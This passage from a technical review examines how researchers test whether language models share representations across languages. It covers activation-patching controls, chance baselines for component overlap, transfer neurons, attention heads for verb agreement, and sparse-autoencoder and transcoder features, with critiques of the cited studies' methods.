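where $h_D$ and $h_R$ are the donor and recipient vectors. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the model does not normally use that direction.

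Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is zero for both prompts. The donor vector is (1, 0) and the recipient vector is (−1, 0). Patching along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives

$$h' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer changes, even though the model did not use that coordinate to distinguish the prompts (it was 0 in both). The patch combined a difference that has no effect with a direction that is normally inactive. Copying the whole donor vector would have set the second coordinate to 0 and correctly left the answer unchanged.

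The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest patching effect. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions this way in feed-forward layers, both in a task about choosing between names and in factual recall. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reduces the risk further by choosing parts of the vector that are as independent of each other as possible, without using the patching effect.

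In the example, patching along the second coordinate alone exposes the illusion. Later layers use only that coordinate, but the patch has no effect because the two prompts have the same value there.

### Controls to run, in order

1. *Replace the recipient's vector with itself.* The output should stay the same. If it changes, there is an error in the code.
2. *Patch every layer, at both the word and the last token.* Don't count success at the last token in the final layers as evidence of sharing.
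3. *Use a donor with different content.* If the answer changes to the donor's concept in the recipient's language, the concept has moved. If the main experiment uses matched content, compare it with shuffled donors.
4. *Use an unrelated donor with the same answer*, such as the same option letter or the same first word. Only an advantage over this donor is evidence that more than the answer has moved.
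5. *Try the mean donor at normal length, and the mean difference.* If they work as well as the matched donor, the effect does not depend on the content of the individual prompt.
6. *Use donors from the recipient's own language pair*, averaging as many of them as in the main experiment. This shows how much performance patching itself costs.
7. *Remove the recipient's languages from any average over languages*, along with close relatives that share its written words.
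8. *Score complete answers with at least two measures*, and report the output language separately from whether the content is right.
9. *If the patch changes only part of the vector, compare it with the whole-vector patch* and with random directions of the same size.
10. *Repeat the experiment with other prompts, language pairs and models.*

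## Comparing neurons, attention heads and learned features across languages

Patching a whole vector shows that it affects the output, but not which parts of the model produce or use it. To find out, researchers compare individual neurons, attention heads, and features learned by a sparse autoencoder. They rank these components for each language, either by how often they are active or by how much altering them changes the output. Then they count how many of the top-ranked components two languages share.

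### How much overlap to expect by chance

If two lists of $k_A$ and $k_B$ components are random draws from the same $N$, they share

$$\frac{k_A k_B}{N}$$

components on average. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random top-20 lists would share 0.4 heads. Two sets of 128 features from a dictionary of 8,192 would share 2. Some studies report the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in either list. Two top-20 lists with 10 heads in common have a Jaccard index of 10/30, or 0.33.

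These baselines are usually too low, because some components are active on almost any text. Suppose 100 of the 128 features active on each sentence are active on every sentence in every language. Two unrelated sentences then share those 100 and almost none of the rest, so their features overlap by about 78% even though the sentences have no content in common.

Non-parallel sentences give a better baseline, because they include this general activity. If translations share 110 features and unrelated sentences share 100, the overlap due to content is

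$$\frac{110-100}{128-100} = 0.36$$

of what was possible, not 110/128, or 0.86. For lists of heads ranked by their causal effect on one task, the equivalent baseline is the overlap with a list from a different task.

The choice of baseline can matter a lot. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for slang-related features in Gemma-2-9B-IT, using a dictionary of 131,072 features. They ranked the features separately in English, Hebrew and Russian, and counted how many were in the top 100 for all three languages. As a baseline, they shuffled the examples' slang and literal labels and repeated the ranking 10,000 times.

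| | Features in all three lists |
|---|---|
| Random lists of 100 | 0.00006 |
| Shuffled labels, average | 0.74 |
| Shuffled labels, highest of 10,000 | 7 |
| Real labels, layer 9 | 9 |
| Real labels, layer 20 | 10 |

The shuffled average is over 10,000 times higher than the value for random lists. The shuffled lists overlap about as much as if they were drawn from a pool of about 1,160 features rather than 131,072, presumably because most features are rarely active on these words. The real overlap still exceeds every shuffled value, but by much less than it exceeds the value for random lists.

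### Neurons that respond to one language

Earlier, a neuron meant one coordinate of a representation. In this line of work, it usually means a unit inside a feed-forward network, whose output is a sum over neurons,

$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. The network computes each activation separately, so its neurons are natural units of comparison in a way that residual-stream coordinates are not.

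In 2024, Tang and colleagues popularised a way to find language-specific neurons. For each neuron, one measures how often it is active in each language, rescales these rates to sum to 1, and computes their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell .$$

The neurons with the lowest entropy are the most language-specific. With five languages, a neuron that is active equally often in all of them has the highest possible entropy. A neuron active on 30% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each other language has about a third of that maximum.

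A low entropy shows only that a neuron activates mostly on one language. A neuron that activates mostly on French text could be responding to its meaning, to accents or to the word "le". Bogdanov and Huang cite Tang and colleagues as evidence that these neurons can be used to steer the output language, but Tezuka and Inoue cite a 2025 study by Mondal and colleagues in which fine-tuning only these neurons was not enough to improve task performance in other languages. Language-specific neurons may therefore help determine which language the model writes in without storing its ability to do a task in that language.

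Tezuka and Inoue suggest a more specific role. In their hypothesis, some neurons move representations from a language's own region into a shared region centred on English, and others move them back out before the model answers. They call both kinds transfer neurons. To find them, they score each neuron by how much its output alone brings the residual stream closer to a target:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{average over sentences of } \big[\cos(u + \alpha_i v_i,\, c) - \cos(u, c)\big].$$

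Here $u$ is the vector just before the feed-forward network and $c$ is the target. For inward neurons (layers 1 to 20 of LLaMA3-8B), $c$ is the average of the representations of English sentences and their translations. For outward neurons (layers 21 to 32), $c$ is the average of the other language's representations alone.

Setting the top 1,000 inward neurons (about 0.2% of the total) to zero sharply reduced the gap in similarity between translations and non-parallel pairs. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Tezuka and Inoue then tested the model on factual questions where its original answer overlapped well with the correct one (an F1 score above 0.5).

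| | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original F1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without inward neurons | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The model clearly needs these neurons, but the pattern does not fit the hypothesis well. Dutch and Italian start out closest to English, so they should need the least transfer, yet they lost the most correct answers. Zeroing the neurons also left more of the similarity gap in place for these two languages than for Japanese and Korean. The loss of correct answers therefore doesn't match the loss of alignment between languages. The neurons may do something more general that the model also needs in English. Asking the same questions in English with the neurons set to zero would test this. So would zeroing other, equally active neurons for comparison, since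 a random neuron probably contributes little to any sentence.

The lists of transfer neurons overlap heavily across languages. For inward neurons, the Jaccard index was 0.75 between Dutch and Italian and 0.39 between Japanese and Dutch. Random lists of 1,000 neurons from those 20 layers would give about 0.002. But the method itself produces some of the overlap, because half of every target comes from English sentences. A neuron that adds a direction common to all text can also score well in every language, since that direction is part of every average.

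The outward lists overlapped less, with Jaccard indices from 0.23 to 0.51 in the pairs reported. Most of these neurons are in the last layer, but location alone cannot explain the overlap, because random lists drawn entirely from that layer would have an index of about 0.04. The strongest outward neurons were also more language-specific than the inward ones, so they are more likely to correspond to the language-specific neurons of earlier studies.

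### Attention heads for verb agreement

Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models use the same heads across 29 languages to make a verb agree with its subject, using six models from five families. Of these languages, 24 change the verb in the contrasts tested and four (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian Bokmål and Swedish) do not. English changes it only in the third person singular, as in "speaks".

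All the prompts follow the pattern "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense:", followed by a pronoun and the start of the verb. In Spanish, "yo meto" (I put) and "tú metes" (you put) might both begin with the token "met" and differ only in the last token, "o" or "es". Gidi and colleagues keep only verbs that split in this way and that the model conjugates correctly. They patch one head's output at a time from the run on one pronoun into the run on the other, and measure how far the model's preference moves towards the donor's ending:

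$$M_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{recipient}}}{\Delta_{\text{donor}} - \Delta_{\text{recipient}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of the donor's ending minus that of the recipient's. A value of 1 means that one head accounts for the whole change. Swedish has no such contrast, because "talar" (speak) is the same for every person. For comparisons that include languages like Swedish, they measure only how much the patch raises the score of the donor's ending.

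Repeating this for every head gives a map of effects for each language. Two languages are compared by correlating the absolute values of their maps within the same model. For pairs of languages with verb agreement, the correlation under the first measure averaged 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the pronouns and the direction of the patch. Under the second measure, the maps of these languages were more similar to one another than to those of languages without agreement. In all six models, English was more similar to the languages with agreement in the third person singular than elsewhere.

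This supports the conclusion that models reuse some of the same heads for agreement across languages. But a correlation of 0.59 may depend on only a few heads, because heads with very large effects dominate it. Removing the signs of the effects also means that a head counts as similar across languages even if it promotes the right ending in Spanish and suppresses it in Finnish.

Noise could also explain the difference between languages with and without agreement. When the correct ending is the same for both pronouns, swapping them may hardly change the ending's score, so the map could be mostly noise. A noisy map correlates weakly with every other map, regardless of which heads the model uses. This would also explain why Gidi and colleagues found low similarity among the languages without agreement, and why English became more similar to the others when its verb changed. To check, one could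 correlate maps from two halves of the prompts in the same language. If the two Swedish maps also correlate weakly, the low similarity between Swedish and Spanish is weak evidence about whether the model uses the same heads for both.

#### Do the overlapping heads do the same job?

Gidi and colleagues also measured how each head divides its attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else when the model selects the ending. In languages that change the verb, the top 20 heads gave the pronoun 29% of their attention on average, compared with 18% in languages that do not.

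For heads in the top 20 of both languages, the similarity of these attention profiles averaged about 0.93. But restricting the comparison to these heads removes much of the evidence against sharing. If Spanish and Finnish have only five top heads in common, the average excludes the other 15 in each list. The comparison also misses cases where different heads have the same function in the two languages.

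Even for the overlapping heads, 0.93 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The same head uses the same weights in every language, so it may attend to similar places even if it has nothing to do with agreement. A profile of three numbers that add up to 1 also leaves little room for difference. If the similarity is a cosine, even the average profiles of the two groups, which Gidi and colleagues describe as clearly separated, have a similarity of 0.98. Useful baselines would be the similarity of a random head with itself across languages, and the similarity between different heads drawn from the two top-20 lists.

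The prompts also limit the result. As Gidi and colleagues acknowledge, a head that helps complete a conjugation table may not be the one that makes verbs agree in ordinary sentences.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A neuron or a head may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what two languages share. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns a vector $h$ into a long list of feature values $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from those values:

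$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are directions in the model's representation space and together form the dictionary. The autoencoder learns to make $\hat h$ close to $h$ while using few features at a time. Bogdanov and Huang report that Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found features for grammatical concepts that several languages share, and confirmed the features' role by intervening on them.

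To find features for slang, Kialy and colleagues used words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire". They scored each feature by taking the share of slang uses on which it was active and subtracting the share of literal uses on which it was active.

Because the same words appear in both groups, a feature shouldn't score highly just for recognising a word. But this control works only if each word has the same proportion of slang uses. For example, if most uses of "fire", which is in both the English and Hebrew word sets, were slang, a feature for fire itself could rank highly in both languages, although it would need a similar coincidence to reach the Russian list. Kialy and colleagues shuffled the labels across all the words in a language. Shuffling them separately for each word would account for differences in the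 proportion of slang uses.

Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. They averaged the directions of the ten shared features from layer 20 and added the result to the residual stream, at six strengths, while the model completed 20 prompts in each of nine languages. Six of the languages, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic, had not been used to select the features. Stronger steering made the text less formal in every language, with correlations between strength and formality ranging from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. Averaged over the six new languages, formality fell from 0.55 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering with random features did not produce the same effect.

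These directions can therefore change the register of the model's output in languages that were not used to define them. It is less clear what the directions represent. About half of the shared features promote recognisable informal vocabulary, such as "dudes" and "vibes", and about 10% of the completions switched language, mostly to English. Kialy and colleagues accept that the features may be partly anchored in English. GPT-4o-mini's formality scores had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ratings in the four languages they checked.

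### Transcoders and circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the vector at one layer, but not how the model computes it. A cross-layer transcoder learns to predict the outputs of the model's feed-forward networks. Each feature is computed from the input to one layer's network and helps predict the outputs of that network and those in later layers. Researchers can then estimate how strongly each feature influences later features and the answer, and draw these influences as a graph.

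*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* applies this to small models whose training text was 20, 50, 70 or 90% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. It measures how evenly each feature responds to the five languages, using the same kind of entropy as for neurons. In the 12-layer models, entropy peaked in the middle layers whatever the proportion of English, but the 4-layer models had no such peak.

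A feature with high entropy is active equally often in each language, but it doesn't necessarily respond to the same content. A feature for full stops could score close to the maximum. The graphs are more informative because they link features to a particular answer. For the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is", the model trained on 90% English failed in Arabic, and its graph lacked a group of features related to men and women. This group appeared in models trained on at most 50% English. Adding it to the failing model's activations, while suppressing features that copied the word "men", produced the right answer.

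This shows that the features can produce the answer in Arabic. It is weaker evidence that their absence caused the original error, because the researchers grouped the features by hand and tried many intervention strengths. Activating features associated with "women" strongly enough might produce that word in almost any context. An equally thorough search with an unrelated group of features would help rule this out.

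The paper also finds features tied to particular languages, mostly in the early and late layers. Replacing one language's late features with another's made words in the new language much more likely, but producing the right word usually took further adjustments. The paper reports that between 77% and 89% of one language's specific features are also specific to another language. This is hard to reconcile with its definition, which requires at least half of the text that activates a language-specific feature to be in that language. A feature could be specific to both French and German only if exactly half of that text came from each, so the reported overlaps must come from a different calculation.

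Word splitting may explain some of the differences between languages. Although the tokenizer's training text was balanced, it used 1.97 tokens per word in Arabic and 1.53 in English, and more of the Arabic tokens were fragments with no meaning of their own. These tokens also had weaker links to the features needed for an answer. But the links were measured from each token's vector before the model had combined the fragments, so one would expect them to be weak. With only five languages, it is also hard to separate the effect of splitting from the effects of script and grammar.

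### Can a feature's value in one language replace its value in another?

The same feature can be active in two languages but play a different role in each. Bogdanov and Huang therefore test whether features are functionally interchangeable by swapping their values between languages while the model solves maths problems.

They gave five models the problems in MGSM in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept those that a model solved in all six. This left between 60 problems for Llama-3.2-3B and 202 for Qwen3-4B, with 15% reserved for testing. At each chosen layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder that keeps the 128 strongest features out of 8,192 to 12,288. They then replayed the model's written solution in one language, the recipient, and took feature values from its solution to the same problem in another, the donor. The swap has four steps:

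1. Compute the feature values of the donor and recipient vectors, matched by their distance from the end of the reasoning.
2. Find the set $S$ of features that are active in both.
3. Give those features the donor's values and leave all the others unchanged.
4. Put the result back into the recipient run and measure how much the prediction at the end of the reasoning changes.

Bogdanov and Huang also add back whatever part of the recipient's vector the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The new vector is therefore

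$$h' = h_R + \sum_{j\in S}\left(f_j^{D} - f_j^{R}\right)d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $D$ and $R$ stand for donor and recipient. If the shared features have the same values in both languages, the swap changes nothing. They measure the change in the prediction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), and divide its average by the average number of swapped features. A lower value counts as greater interchangeability.

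#### Training features to match across languages

They repeated the test with a second autoencoder, trained to give similar feature values to any two tokens from solutions to the same problem. Its extra loss is

$$-\text{average over } i \text{ of } \log\frac{\sum_{j\in P_i}\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\cos(f_i, f_j)}{0.1},$$

where $P_i$ contains the other tokens from the same problem, in any language. This contrastive autoencoder raised CKA between the languages' feature values at nearly every layer, but it often failed to lower the disruption per feature.

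| Model | Shared features, ordinary | Shared features, contrastive | Rise in CKA | Layers where disruption per feature fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Bogdanov and Huang conclude that geometric similarity is an unreliable guide to functional interchangeability. The results support this, particularly in Llama, where CKA rose most but interchangeability improved at fewer than half the layers. But both autoencoders were applied to the same unchanged model, so the rise in CKA reflects how the second one represents the activations and is not evidence that the model itself represents the languages more similarly.

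Gemma has by far the highest overlap, yet swapping its features was the most disruptive in total. Bogdanov and Huang note that about 90% of its features are shared regardless of the problem, so most of the overlap comes from features that are active on any of this text. The features they inspected in four of the models also related more to the form of a solution than to its mathematics. Many responded to the punctuation at the end of the reasoning, and one to the verb before the answer ("ist" in German, "es" in Spanish).

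#### What the per-feature score hides

Dividing the KL by the number of swapped features can make an increase in total disruption look like an improvement. At layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B, the contrastive autoencoder lowered the KL per feature from 0.046 to 0.029 but raised the number of swapped features from about 19 to 47, so the total KL rose from about 0.88 to 1.36. By the same calculation, the total fell in 19 of the 25 Qwen layers and rose in the other six. In Gemma, both the total and the KL per feature got worse, so the division does not explain that result.

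The training itself can also reduce the disruption. The extra loss pulls the languages' feature values together, which tends to shrink the differences in the swap formula. A smaller change to the vector usually disturbs the prediction less, whether or not the model uses the features the same way in both languages.

Using donors from a different problem helps separate these effects, as shuffled donors do in activation patching. If the shared features carry content, these donors should be more disruptive than donors from the same problem. Bogdanov and Huang tested this at seven layers. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the KL per feature, multiplied by 1,000, first for donors from the same problem and then for donors from a different one.

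| Model and layer | Ordinary: same, different | Ratio | Contrastive: same, different | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 29 | 8.8, 11.4 | 0.77 | 4.4, 7.1 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 24 | 8.1, 9.2 | 0.88 | 2.6, 3.2 | 0.81 |
| Llama, 17 | 14.4, 20.6 | 0.70 | 49.5, 74.1 | 0.67 |
| Llama, 25 | 9.4, 10.6 | 0.89 | 5.1, 8.0 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, 21 | 8.8, 8.1 | 1.09 | 16.0, 19.1 | 0.84 |
| Phi, 3 | 6.1, 1.9 | 3.21 | 1.0, 1.1 | 0.91 |
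| Phi, 15 | 3.4, 4.2 | 0.81 | 19.5, 33.3 | 0.59 |

In 12 of the 14 comparisons, a donor from the same problem was less disruptive than one from a different problem, so the features carry something specific to the problem. In both Qwen models, however, a donor from a different problem was less disruptive with the contrastive autoencoder than a donor from the same problem was with the ordinary autoencoder. Much of the apparent gain in Qwen therefore comes from the contrastive autoencoder making any swap less disruptive, whichever problem the donor comes from.

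The contrastive autoencoder lowered the ratio at all seven layers, including Gemma's. A lower ratio means that the right problem has a greater advantage over a wrong one, so by this measure the autoencoder made the shared features more specific to the problem, even where total disruption rose. Each result comes from a single layer and has no error bars, and Llama had only about nine test problems.

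Bogdanov and Huang's same-language control swaps values between two copies of the same solution. This changes nothing, so the control can't show how much of the disruption comes from the change of language. The model wrote its German and French solutions independently, so they may be at different steps 50 tokens before the end, and that mismatch could also cause disruption. Swapping between two different French solutions to the same problem would measure the disruption that occurs without a change of language.

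Another problem is that Bogdanov and Huang trained the autoencoders on activations rescaled to give every coordinate the same spread, but fed them unscaled activations in the main experiment. When they repeated the test with rescaled activations at six layers, the result for the contrastive autoencoder changed at three, all in Llama or Phi, and stayed the same at the two Qwen layers. The one Gemma layer they tried gave no valid swaps. Scale could also partly explain Gemma's 90% overlap, if a few very large coordinates activate the same features for any input.

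### Results that depend on the dictionary

Whether a feature is shared can also depend on how many features the dictionary has. Suppose a model represents 1,000 concepts in six languages, and each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part. One dictionary could have one feature for each concept and one for each language, 1,006 in total, with two active for each vector. Another could have a separate feature for each concept in each language, 6,000 in total, with one active for each vector. Both reconstruct every vector perfectly, but "cat" and "chat" share a feature only in the first.

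Training rewards using few features at a time, so it favours the second dictionary if there is room for it. With less room, it would have to produce the first. A lack of shared features is therefore weak evidence that the model itself keeps its languages separate. Comparing dictionaries of several sizes would show whether the overlap depends on dictionary size.

A dictionary's reconstruction error, the part of a vector it fails to rebuild, may differ between languages, and comparing features cannot show what that part contains. In the transcoder study, training stopped once the dictionaries explained more than 70% of the variance, so they could miss almost 30% of it. The error matters even more in Bogdanov and Huang's experiment, because the swap does not change it. At layers 16 and 19 of Qwen3-1.7B, the contrastive autoencoder had three to four times the reconstruction error of the ordinary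 one. These were also the layers where the disruption per feature fell most, from over 0.04 to about 0.003. The contrastive autoencoder may have done well there partly because it captured less of the vector, leaving less to swap.

A dictionary trained mostly on English text is more likely to learn distinctions that matter in English. It may then reconstruct a French sentence from English-related features with a large error, and the overlap between the languages will look high because the dictionary has few French features. For this reason, the transcoder study trained its dictionaries on equal amounts of text in each language. Researchers using an existing dictionary can at least report the reconstruction error for each language separately.

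Training runs with different random seeds may divide the same information into different features, because several dictionaries can describe the same activations about equally well, as in the example with six languages. The transcoder study lists a single seed for its dictionaries and acknowledges that it did not fully examine sensitivity to the seed. Features are numbered differently in each run, so researchers who repeat the training should compare the amount of overlap and the effects of interventions, not the lists of feature numbers.
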